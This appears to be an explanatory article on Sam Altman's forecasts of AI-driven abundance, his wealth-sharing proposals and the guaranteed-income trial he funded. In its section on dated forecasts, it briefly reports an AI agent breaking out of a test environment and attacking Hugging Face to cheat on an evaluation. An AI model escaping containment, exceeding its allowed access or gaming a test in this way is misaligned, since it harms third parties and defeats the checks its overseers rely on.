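# Sam Altman's vision of AI abundance, income and human meaning

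## What Altman predicts and why he expects prices to fall

Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Since 2021 he has argued that artificial intelligence will make most goods cheap, that the new wealth must reach everyone through shared ownership, and that people will find new work and purpose once machines do their current work. He calls the result abundance, meaning that intelligence and energy will cost very little, and so most goods will too.

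Altman's forecasts carry weight because he sees OpenAI's models before the public does and directs much of the spending that determines how fast they improve. Those models now reach more than a billion people, according to *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. But forecasts of limitless demand for AI also help OpenAI's case with investors, and the company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. When one of Altman's essays appeared in September 2024, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wondered in *An AI Call to Arms* whether he had timed it to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion. Siegler thought it more likely that Altman was aiming at the UN General Assembly, since he wanted governments to help with chips and power.

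Altman made his case in three essays. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (March 2021), he predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero, and he proposed taxing companies and land to pay every adult citizen a share. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence (AI that outperforms the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual work) might arrive in "a few thousand days". In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had started and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

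In the first essay, Altman also warned that power would shift from labour to capital and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. Economists track that shift through the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or land. Altman accompanies his forecasts with proposals for paying people because cheap goods are little use to someone with no income. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, with no means test. A guaranteed income is also regular and unconditional, but it goes to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes.

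### How cheap labour becomes cheap goods

People can afford more either because they earn more or because prices fall. Altman thinks lower prices are better because they make everyone wealthier at once. He argues that labour is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain. The price of a loaf covers the wages of the baker, the miller, the driver, the farmhand and the people who built the oven and the truck. If software and robots do all of that work, the cost of renting them replaces wages at every level.

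Altman expects data centres to become cheaper if robots can build them, along with more robots. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. He expects the cost of intelligence to settle near the cost of electricity, because a data centre that machines build and run has few other costs. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Even at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a query costs less than a hundredth of a cent. He also says that AI speeds up research, including research on AI, and suggests that a decade's worth of science might one day take a year or a month.

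The best evidence for these predictions is the falling price of AI itself. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example was the price per token, the fragment of text by which AI companies bill their customers. By his count, it fell about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than tenfold a year, which compounds to only about 32-fold over eighteen months.

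The cuts have continued, but unevenly. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI reduced the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens, and that of the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, to $2. Friar also described a small working example of Altman's loop, in which a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped rewrite the software that runs OpenAI's models and cut the cost of serving them by 20%. She cautioned, however, that customers care about the cost of a finished job, including retries, errors and human oversight. That cost need not fall as fast as token prices.

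### Halving, and what cannot halve

Moore's law is the observation that, for decades, computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman extends it to housing, education, food and clothing, asking readers to imagine all their prices halving every two years. Five halvings in ten years would reduce a price to 1/32 of its original level, so a $32,000 car would cost $1,000 after ten years and about $31 after twenty.

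Every part of the price has to fall for this to work. If a share *s* of a good's price becomes *k* times cheaper and the rest stays the same, the new price, as a fraction of the old, is (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*. However large *k* is, this fraction can't fall below 1 − *s*.

A hypothetical $400,000 house might include $160,000 of labour, $120,000 of materials and $120,000 of land. If labour became free, the price would fall by 40%, labour's share, to $240,000. If the price instead halved every two years for a decade, it would fall to $12,500. Altman would answer, fairly, that the cost of materials is also largely labour, further up the supply chain. But even if materials became free too, the buyer would still pay $120,000 for the land.

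Altman's own example avoids this difficulty by assuming that robots build the house "on land you already own", from materials they mine on the site. A renter has no such land. Later in the essay, he estimates what his American Equity Fund could pay out from a tax on companies and land. There he assumes that the value of private land in the United States, about $30 trillion, will roughly double in a decade because land is one of the few truly finite assets. He expects the tax to lower land values by about 15%. If the land in the invented house doubles in price, without that reduction, the house costs $360,000 with free labour, a saving of only 10%, and $240,000 with free labour and materials.

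By 2025 Altman had made the exception explicit, writing in *Three Observations* that the price of many goods would fall dramatically, while the price of luxury goods and "inherently limited resources like land" might rise even more dramatically. His slogan "Moore's Law for Everything" therefore doesn't apply to land, which is a large part of what a household pays for its home.

### Official prices since the first essay

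The consumer price index tracks what urban households in the United States pay for goods and services. The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for March 2021, the month of the first essay, with those for October 2026 in its *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The percentages are calculated from index levels that are not seasonally adjusted.

| Category | March 2021 | October 2026 | Change |
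|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 264.9 | 337.5 | +27.4% |
| Shelter | 330.1 | 432.7 | +31.1% |
| Food | 271.8 | 352.4 | +29.6% |
| Medical care services | 573.0 | 657.1 | +14.7% |
| Physicians' services | 407.0 | 441.3 | +8.4% |
| Hospital services | 361.5 | 466.6 | +29.1% |
| Electricity | 216.5 | 307.7 | +42.1% |

If prices had halved every two years from March 2021, the index for all items would now be about 38. Altman gave no starting date for his halvings, so this does not refute him, but the table shows no sign that they have begun. Healthcare comes closest, since medical care services rose in price about half as fast as prices in general and are now about 10% cheaper relative to everything else. Hospital services kept pace with inflation, though, and nothing in the index suggests that AI caused the relative fall in medical care prices.

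Between December 1997 and October 2026, education prices more than tripled, with the index rising from 100 to 326.6. Over the same period, the index for information and information processing, which covers telephones, computers and internet services, fell by almost a third, from 100 to 68.9. Altman described the same split in 2021, when he noted that televisions and computers had become cheaper in America while housing, healthcare and higher education had not. The fall in electronics prices has since slowed. Prices of information technology goods fell 6.5% in the year to March 2021, whereas a newer index for information technology hardware and services was almost unchanged from December 2024.

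These figures are very different from an 80% cut in the price of an AI model, and the weights in the index help to explain why. Shelter makes up about 35% of the basket, while information and information processing makes up about 3%. If AI made that whole category free, the cost of living would fall by about 3%. Households buy little AI directly, so it can lower their bills substantially only by making the other things they buy cheaper to produce.

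### The slowest input

The house example illustrates what economists usually call William Baumol's "cost disease". When some industries improve quickly and others hardly at all, the slow ones become relatively more expensive and take up a larger share of spending. The fast industries shrink as a share of the economy, so overall growth slows towards the pace of the others. The same thing happens within a single project. If a drug needs two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and approval, making the laboratory work a thousand times faster saves at most two of the ten years.

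The economist Tyler Cowen raised several such limits with Altman in October 2025, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Cowen said rents would be hard to bring down because "land is land" and the law restricts building on it. He said energy might become more expensive in the short run, and food with it. Medical inventions could also raise spending, he said, because people who live to 98 would keep paying for treatment until then. Altman bet that food would get cheaper and said he would be very disappointed if it had not done so within a decade. He expected healthcare to cost less as cures replaced expensive treatment for chronic disease. He conceded that housing "just looks super hard" and saw no direct way for AI to solve it soon.

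Altman also accepts that electricity is a limit. When asked what he would want more of to get more computing power, he answered "electrons", which he expected to come from natural gas at first and from fusion and solar power later. *Abundant Intelligence*, his blog post of September 2025, had set the goal of building a factory that produces a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. In his account, the cost of intelligence can fall only as far as the cost of electricity, and American households now pay 42% more for electricity than when he published the first essay. That increase hardly matters for a single chatbot query, but it matters more for a plan to run much of the economy on data centres and robots.

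His general reply to the economists is that the limits are temporary. Robots that can run a whole supply chain can also build power stations, and faster science can produce cures and cheap fusion, so each bottleneck is eventually removed. This is convincing when an input is scarce because labor or knowledge is lacking. It is much less convincing when the limit is a zoning rule or the number of people who can live in the middle of San Francisco. It also leaves the timing largely unclear. The slowest remaining input limits the pace of progress at any moment, and power stations and clinical trials take years.

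### A "forever deflationary world"

Speaking in Washington in March 2026, Altman suggested that gross domestic product (GDP) might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", as Lichtenberg reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026). This need not mean that people would be poorer, because GDP in money terms shrinks when prices fall faster than output grows. An economy that sells 100 chairs at $10 each has a GDP of $1,000. If it sells 300 chairs at $2 each, its GDP in money terms is $600, although people have three times as many chairs. Real GDP, which values output at constant prices, would triple.

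Deflation causes trouble for amounts fixed in money, such as debts. A family with a $300,000 mortgage still owes the same sum as wages and house prices fall. Lichtenberg compared Altman's remark to a widely read essay by Citrini Research, which warned of spiralling deflation and economic chaos within 18 months. Deflation could also interfere with Altman's own plan, because his 2021 fund reaches its full tax rate only after GDP has grown by half. If the law measured GDP without adjusting for price changes, permanent deflation could prevent it from ever growing that much. For now the question is hypothetical, since American consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September 2026.

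### How the dated forecasts have turned out

In March 2021 Altman predicted that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, and within that time they did. By the spring of 2026 he was describing entrepreneurs in India who relied on AI for their companies' legal work. He had already told Cowen that conversations with an "AI doctor or AI lawyer" deserved the same legal protection as those with human ones. These programs should have lowered prices, but they have not, and a visit to the doctor costs more than it did in 2021.

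In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". Four months later he told Cowen on *Conversations with Tyler* that GPT-5 offered the first "glimmer of AI doing new science", though only in very tiny things, and that GPT-6 might make the real leap. By July 2026 OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to improve speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster, and that this improvement made token generation more than 15% more efficient. That gain is evidence for his 2026 forecast. Altman also told the newspaper Die Welt in September 2025 that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models able to do things "that we ourselves cannot do", according to Fortune (2025).

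In the same essay, Altman writes that robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027. Much of the case for cheap goods depends on this forecast, which is not yet due. Its wording is loose, since factories have used robots for decades. A fair test would be whether a machine can take on many unfamiliar jobs.

Altman's prediction that superintelligence could arrive in "a few thousand days" is the hardest to score. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 days is just under fourteen. Counting from September 2024, about 800 days ago, that means between early 2030 and mid-2038, though Altman added that it might take longer.

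He has since sounded more certain. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told a podcast in July 2026, using the term for the point at which AI overtakes humans, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group was not persuaded, noting that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI could shut them down. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's earlier description of superintelligence as AI "vastly smarter than humans", and one breakout does not show that kind of superiority across nearly all intellectual work.

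Altman has been better at predicting what AI would be able to do than how soon it would change the economy. By early March 2026 he was calling the spread of AI "surprisingly slow" (Fortune, 2026). In August he told the podcaster David Senra, "I think I was wrong about a few things," as quoted in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*. The first was how much inertia the economy has. He had expected upheaval soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools as before. He welcomed this because it would probably make the transition smoother. But a slower transition also delays cheap goods, because a firm that has not changed how it works has no savings to pass on. The Next Web noted that Altman did not say how far off the timelines are, or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considers wrong.

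## How the wealth would be shared: from basic income to ownership

Altman's case for redistribution starts from his warning that power will shift from labour to capital. In 2021 he argued that progressive income taxes had done a poor job of reducing inequality and would do a much worse one in future.

Whether that shift happens depends on how machines and workers combine. While they are complements, a firm that buys more machines also needs more people to work with them, so investment raises wages. The economist Phil Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, thinks economies have worked this way so far, but argues that advanced enough AI would make capital a substitute for labour. An owner could then expand without hiring anyone, and people who began with more capital would pull further ahead.

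Governments would be affected too, because they rely mainly on taxes on wages and consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that the taxes that fund modern states could become irrelevant one after another as AI transforms the economy. At a seminar on Altman's essay, William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, agreed with Altman that raising income tax mostly means taxing labour (transcript in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, 2022).

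### The American Equity Fund

Altman expected companies and land to become the main sources of wealth, so he proposed taxing both. Under his American Equity Fund, every company above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of its market value each year in its own shares. Private landowners would pay a tax in dollars equal to 2.5% of their land's value. All citizens over 18 would receive a yearly payment in dollars and shares, to use as they liked.

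A company would pay the share tax in new shares, not cash. A company with 975 million shares would create 25 million more and give them to the fund, which would then hold 2.5% of the total. The existing owners would bear the cost, because each would hold a slightly smaller part of the company. If this happened every year, their combined stake would fall to about 78% after ten years and about half after 27. Altman preferred this to a tax on profits, which companies can disguise, defer or move offshore. He borrowed his case for taxing land from Henry George, an American political economist of the late 1800s. Altman argued that land gains value from the businesses, transport and people around it, so its owner should share that gain with them.

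The tax would start low and reach 2.5% only once GDP had grown by 50% after the law passed. Altman also wanted a constitutional amendment to fix the permitted range of the tax, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money. He would ban anyone from selling, pledging or borrowing against future payments. Otherwise, a lender could buy a poor family's dividend for a lump sum, leaving the family without the later payments. The plan wouldn't stop people from selling shares they had already received, though.

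### What the fund would pay

Altman estimated that after ten years each of America's 250 million adults would get about $13,500 a year. He assumed that company and land values would double over the decade and that the tax would lower both by 15%. Repeating his calculation gives almost the same figure.

| | Value in 2021 | After doubling | After a 15% fall | Tax at 2.5% | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
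| Companies | $50 trillion | $100 trillion | $85 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $8,500 in shares |
| Land | $30 trillion | $60 trillion | $51 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $5,100 in cash |
| Total | $80 trillion | $160 trillion | $136 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $13,600 |

Every $10 trillion of taxable value would pay each adult $1,000 a year. If values had grown as Altman projected since March 2021, a fund taxing at its full rate would be paying each adult about $10,100 a year by the end of 2026.

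American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, or about $48,000 for every adult, working or not. A payment of $13,600 would replace 28% of that. A 2.5% tax would replace all of it only if the taxable companies and land were worth $480 trillion, three and a half times Altman's projection. He counts on falling prices to make the payment go further.

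The assumed 15% fall in values looks too small. Without the tax, a buyer who wants a 5% return would pay $100,000 for land that earns $5,000 a year. With a yearly tax of 2.5% of the price, the same buyer would pay only about $66,700, a third less. The price would fall by just 15% if the buyer wanted a return of about 14%. If company and land values both fell by a third, the payment would be about $10,700. Cutting other taxes, which Altman thinks the fund might eventually allow, could soften the fall.

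The estimate also depends on the tax reaching its full rate within the decade, which would require GDP to grow by 4.1% a year. Altman noted that GDP took 13 years to grow by 50% up to 2019, which is about 3.2% a year, but he expected growth to be extremely rapid once AI arrived.

Only $5,100 of the payment, or $425 a month, would come as cash. People with no other income would have to sell their shares to pay rent, and the buyers would be people with money to spare. The fund would hand out new shares every year, but the households that most needed them would struggle to keep them.

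### From cash to compute

In May 2026 Altman told The Atlantic that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had, and was more interested in "collective ownership". JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* called this a notable shift, but it was smaller than it sounds because he had already made the case for ownership in 2021, while he was helping to fund a study of monthly cash payments. At the GovAI seminar a year later, he said "Make everybody an owner" and called basic income only half the solution. He added that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad" and that the audience should take his technological ones more seriously.

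His idea of what people should own has changed more. In 2024 he suggested universal basic compute, which would give everyone "a slice of GPT-7's compute", a share of the computing capacity behind a future OpenAI model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research, Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reported.

He returned to the idea in July 2025 with the comedian Theo Von, whose worries about AI he mostly shared, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* summarised the two possible futures he described. In one, powerful AI is free, and everyone becomes more productive and richer. In the other, its value goes to its owners, and society needs a new way to distribute wealth. Altman doubted that monthly cheques would be good for people and wanted them to have "an ownership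 share in whatever the AI creates" (Rude Vulture, *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*). One version would give each of the world's eight billion people a trillion tokens to use, pool or sell.

At the July 2026 price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a trillion input tokens cost $200,000. Eight billion such grants would cost $1,600 trillion, more than ten times the world's yearly output, so grants of this size would be feasible only if AI became far cheaper. But if token prices fell tenfold a year, the rate Altman has estimated, each grant would be worth $200 after three years. The tokens might still be valuable to someone running a business, but they would soon be worth too little to pay anyone's rent.

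Altman told The Atlantic that the ownership could be "in compute or in equities or something else". Weeks argues in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes of this kind would make people dependent on a company in matters where they now have rights as citizens, and that real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes. The objection applies well to compute, since OpenAI would still run the machines and could change the model or the terms of use. It applies less to the American Equity Fund, which is a tax that Congress would have to pass.

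### The Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI set out a broader programme in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). Its main proposal for sharing wealth is a Public Wealth Fund, which the government would manage and AI companies would help to seed. The fund would buy stakes in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI also proposed that unemployment payments and wage insurance rise automatically when job losses from AI pass a set threshold.

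For people who keep their jobs, OpenAI suggested trials of a 32-hour or four-day week "with no loss in pay", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Employers would have to keep output and service steady during the trial. If they did, they could make the shorter week permanent or give the saved hours back as paid leave.

The 2021 plan gave a tax rate, a tax base and an estimated payment that other people could check, but the 2026 programme has none of these. OpenAI wants higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on "sustained AI-driven returns" and on automated labour, but it names no rates. It also gives no size for the fund and leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the financing, as The Decoder pointed out in *Less work, equal pay*. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and Altman likewise called the American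 Equity Fund a conversation starter.

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share. OpenAI's stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at its valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake*. That would amount to a one-time payment of $170 for each American adult. If the stake were instead held in a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year, each adult could receive about $7 a year. The 2021 tax would have taken roughly the same stake from OpenAI in two years and continued to take more each year.

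Altman's model for the new fund is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. It holds more than $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Alaska has about 740,000 people, so the fund holds roughly $120,000 per person. Holding the same amount for each of 250 million adults would take $30 trillion. Contributions of 5% from a handful of AI companies would fall far short of that, even if those companies became several times more valuable.

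Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock in a one-time tax, Fortune (2026) reported, and Altman has spoken to Sanders about how their plans overlap. Half of OpenAI would be worth about $1,700 per adult. President Trump has instead discussed voluntary stakes. Congress would have to create a fund in either case, and American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* found it unclear how OpenAI would transfer the shares. In July, Fortune (2026) also asked what would happen to the payments if AI companies failed to make money and their share prices fell. The American Equity Fund would spread that risk across all large companies and land.

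### Collecting the tax

Valuing the assets is difficult. For land, Altman suggested using federal assessors, or local valuations that would be redone whenever sale prices differed too much from them. Private companies have no daily share price, so he would let those with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue build up a tax debt in shares until they went public, or pay in cash if they stayed private for long. OpenAI would be one of these companies until it lists, and its $852 billion valuation comes from a funding round.

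Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but expected people to move their money into untaxed assets such as gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a yacht does not compound, so buying one is not a way to keep growing richer outside the tax. He was willing to give up some fairness for a tax that was easier to run. He was more worried that companies would pay out cash to shareholders instead of investing it. A company worth $100 billion, with $20 billion in cash, could cut its yearly tax from $2.5 billion to $2 billion by paying out that cash.

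Companies might also leave the country. Altman proposed taxing them according to the share of their revenue that comes from America, wherever they are based. Gale thought the international problems could be solved, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. Altman hoped all countries would one day agree on a single rate, but conceded at the GovAI seminar that this was "probably a pipe dream".

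Altman offered much less to people in other countries. A worker in the Philippines who loses a job to an American AI model would get nothing from an American fund. When a participant raised this problem, Altman said the world would eventually need a global solution. He guessed that low-wage countries would benefit most from AI, but said he had not thought about it in depth and could be totally wrong. Gale expected resources to flow towards the United States and Europe if they led in AI. The trillion-token grant would go to everyone on Earth, but the Public Wealth Fund is another plan for Americans.

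### A government with shares in AI companies

Some critics see the 2026 programme as a way to avoid regulation. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) links it to growing competition and OpenAI's coming stock-market listing. Prospect suggests that a wealth fund may be best seen as a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". In OpenAI's defence, the programme also asks for audits of AI models and a system for companies to report dangerous near-misses. But the audits would cover only a few companies and the most advanced models, and proposals without rates or dates commit OpenAI to nothing.

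The 5% stake would create a conflict of interest whatever OpenAI's motives. The government would have money at risk when deciding whether to restrict a model's release, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted. According to Tom's Hardware, the offer came days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6. The stake could also make a bailout of OpenAI more likely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*.

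Altman regards this kind of shared interest as the main advantage of ownership. At the GovAI seminar he compared giving someone $3,000 with giving them a share of Amazon. If Amazon's share price then rises by 25%, the person with cash resents its founder, Jeff Bezos, for getting richer, while the person with the share is pleased. A regulator with shares would be pleased too, which is a problem when its job is to restrict the company. Altman saw this danger in 2021, when he wrote that strong leadership would have to balance the desire for higher share prices against protecting the environment and human rights, but he did not say what would make leaders do so.

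### Bargaining power without work

If Congress created the American Equity Fund, a later Congress could try to cut it, and the people living on it would need some way to resist. Workers have leverage because they can strike and because governments need the taxes on their wages. People who live on a dividend would still have votes, but they would have no work to withhold. Altman's proposed constitutional amendment might set a minimum for the tax as well as a maximum, but it would protect people only as long as those in power obeyed it.

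*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a broader version of this argument. It describes how ordinary incentives could cause people to lose influence over the main systems of society, even without a hostile AI or a sudden technical leap. A firm replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and a government that collects more tax from data centres than from payrolls focuses more on the data centres. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the public with little that those in power need. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that AI that replaces labour would also make existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge.

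The argument has some historical support. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because factories needed literate workers and brought them together in cities, where they could organise and strike. Trammell and Ho (2026) set out this account in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, but warn that it may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour employers hardly value, including the disabled and above all the elderly, and these payments need not stop.

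The pensioners are a weaker precedent than they seem, because most of them paid taxes for decades and the workers who now support them expect to grow old themselves. A population that had never worked could not appeal to either fact. But *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that pessimistic scenarios such as *Gradual Disempowerment* assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who saw that they were losing power might use what they had left to slow AI down or secure better terms.

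Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that earns the income. Altman's ideas fall at several points on their scale.

| Proposal | What citizens control | Altman's version |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | None |
| Universal basic income | Only their votes for the government that taxes the owners | Cash payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Shares, through the government | Public Wealth Fund |
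| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own names | Share payments from the American Equity Fund |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they can shut down | None |

The kill switch would let citizens turn off some of the machines, just as workers can now walk out of a factory. Trammell and Ho admit it might sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks, but it shows what fully replacing the strike would involve.

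The table also shows that although Altman talks more about ownership than he did in 2021, the Public Wealth Fund would give citizens less control than the American Equity Fund. A government fund has one advantage: it can vote a large block of shares together, while 250 million small shareholders would struggle to agree. But the government would control those votes, and citizens might no longer be able to discipline it. The details could still change, since Axios reported that the 5% stakes might go into individual investment accounts.

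Shares in people's own names are harder to take away than a yearly payment. A government can cut a payment in a budget, but seizing small investors' shares would alarm large investors too. This is the best argument for Altman's original plan, but it holds only if people keep their shares. After ten years at the full rate, citizens who never sold would together hold about 22% of every large company. Those who had sold their shares to pay the rent would have only the next year's payment to rely on.

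Altman's claim that ownership aligns people's interests is harder to accept for someone whose job is at risk. If a year's grant of $8,500 in shares rose by 25%, the owner would gain about $2,100. If the shares rose because AI had replaced a worker on $48,000 a year, that gain would make up for less than 5% of the worker's lost annual pay.

Altman has not claimed to have solved the problem. In March 2026 he said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people cannot outwork a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI. "I don't think anyone knows what to do," he said, as Lichtenberg reported. In August he told David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). When a questioner at the GovAI seminar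 asked whether citizens should have a say in decisions as well as a share of the wealth, he said both were really important. None of his funding plans explains how citizens would get a say in decisions.

Trammell and Ho warn that the range of politically possible schemes may begin to shrink as AI advances. People have the most bargaining power while employers still need them. Altman wanted small payments from the American Equity Fund to start soon so that people could get used to them, but the fund would reach its full rate only after the economy had grown by half. If AI drives that growth by replacing workers, most of the promised money would come due after they had lost much of their power to secure it.

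## What $1,000 a month did in the study Altman funded

Before Altman became more interested in ownership, he helped pay for a test of cash payments. In 2016, when he was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, he offered to fund a basic income experiment, according to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). The project became OpenResearch, a nonprofit separate from OpenAI, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024).

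The trial tested a guaranteed income rather than a universal one. Two nonprofits paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. That is $12,000 a year, close to the $13,500 Altman projected for his American Equity Fund, although the trial paid all of it in cash.

### Who paid, and who did the research

The transfers cost almost $40 million, of which $24 million came from OpenAI through OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. That total matches the study's design, in which 1,000 people received $36,000 each and 2,000 received $1,800 each, for a total of $39.6 million.

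Other accounts divide the money differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food* lists $14 million from Altman himself, $15 million from Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab. The Hustle's *What happened in Sam Altman’s basic income study* gives a total of $60 million, with $14 million from Altman and $46 million from other sources. These figures can't all describe the same funding, but each account lists Altman or OpenAI as a major donor.

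The university says research grants, including money from the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation, paid for the design, data collection and analysis. But in *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) thank private donors for supporting the research as well as the payments, so the two budgets were not completely separate.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) reports the main results. Two of the six authors, Elizabeth Rhodes and Patrick Krause, work at OpenResearch, so the team was not fully independent of Altman. The other four work at universities. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick flattering results, and they used the earnings that employers report to state governments as well as participants' own answers.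 Pathways to Work, a US government clearinghouse for research on employment programmes, rates the study's design "High".

### How the trial worked

The participants lived in ten counties in and around Dallas and nine in and around Chicago. They were 21 to 40 years old, with 2019 household incomes at or below 300% of the federal poverty line. Those incomes averaged about $29,900, so the payment raised them by 40%. The organisers left out people in subsidised housing or on federal disability benefits, who might have lost that help by taking the money.

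Most participants joined after receiving a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month, and everyone received $50 at first. Once all 3,000 had enrolled, the researchers picked 1,000 at random to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000, the control group, kept receiving $50 a month.

Random selection matters because people's incomes were changing anyway. In OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients' average individual income, excluding the transfer, rose 70% between enrolment and the third year, from $21,355 to $36,278. The control group's rose 80%, from $21,217 to $38,167. Without a control group, readers might have credited the cash with the recipients' 70% increase. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference between the groups is the best measure of what the cash did.

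The $50 gave the control group a reason to keep answering questions. Without it, many members might have dropped out, and those who remained might no longer have resembled the recipients. In the trial, 97% of participants answered the main survey after 18 months of payments and 96% after 30 months. Because the control group received $50, the trial measured the effect of an extra $950 a month, not $1,000.

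### Less work and more leisure

Recipients worked a little less. Their own income, apart from the transfer, was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's, and they were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. They worked one to two fewer hours a week, and their partners' hours fell by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Most of the change came from people leaving their main job rather than a second one. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months.

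The estimated effects have grown since Vivalt and colleagues first published them.

| Effect of the cash | July 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income a year, without the transfer | −$1,500 | −$1,800 | −$1,800 |
| Share of participants in work | −2.0 points | −3.9 points | −4.1 points |
| Participants' hours a week | −1.3 to −1.4 | −1 to −2 | −1 to −2 |
| Household income lost per dollar given | at least 21 cents | 29 cents | 28 cents |

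Much of the change in the employment figure comes from employers' records. Surveys alone still show a fall of only 2.3 points. The records that employers file with state unemployment-insurance agencies show a fall of 6.6 points, but they miss some contract and gig work. The latest headline figure combines the two sources and has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.3 points, so the true fall could be less than one point or more than seven.

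The payments seem to have affected younger people's work most. In its 2024 analysis, OpenResearch found that recipients under 30 were about four percentage points less likely to work, while those over 30 worked as often as the control group. Some of the younger recipients may have been studying instead, but these comparisons are exploratory and the differences could be due to chance.

Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. They found no improvement across 35 measures of job quality and could rule out an average pay rise of more than 58 cents an hour, although supporters of guaranteed income often hope it will let people hold out for better jobs. Recipients were more likely to apply for work but sent fewer applications. They became more interested in starting a business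 but were not significantly more likely to start one. The new businesses were small, such as T-shirt printing or a vending machine in an apartment block.

In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the control group. The difference was no longer significant in the second year, and it had disappeared by the end of the study.

### Health, savings, children and politics

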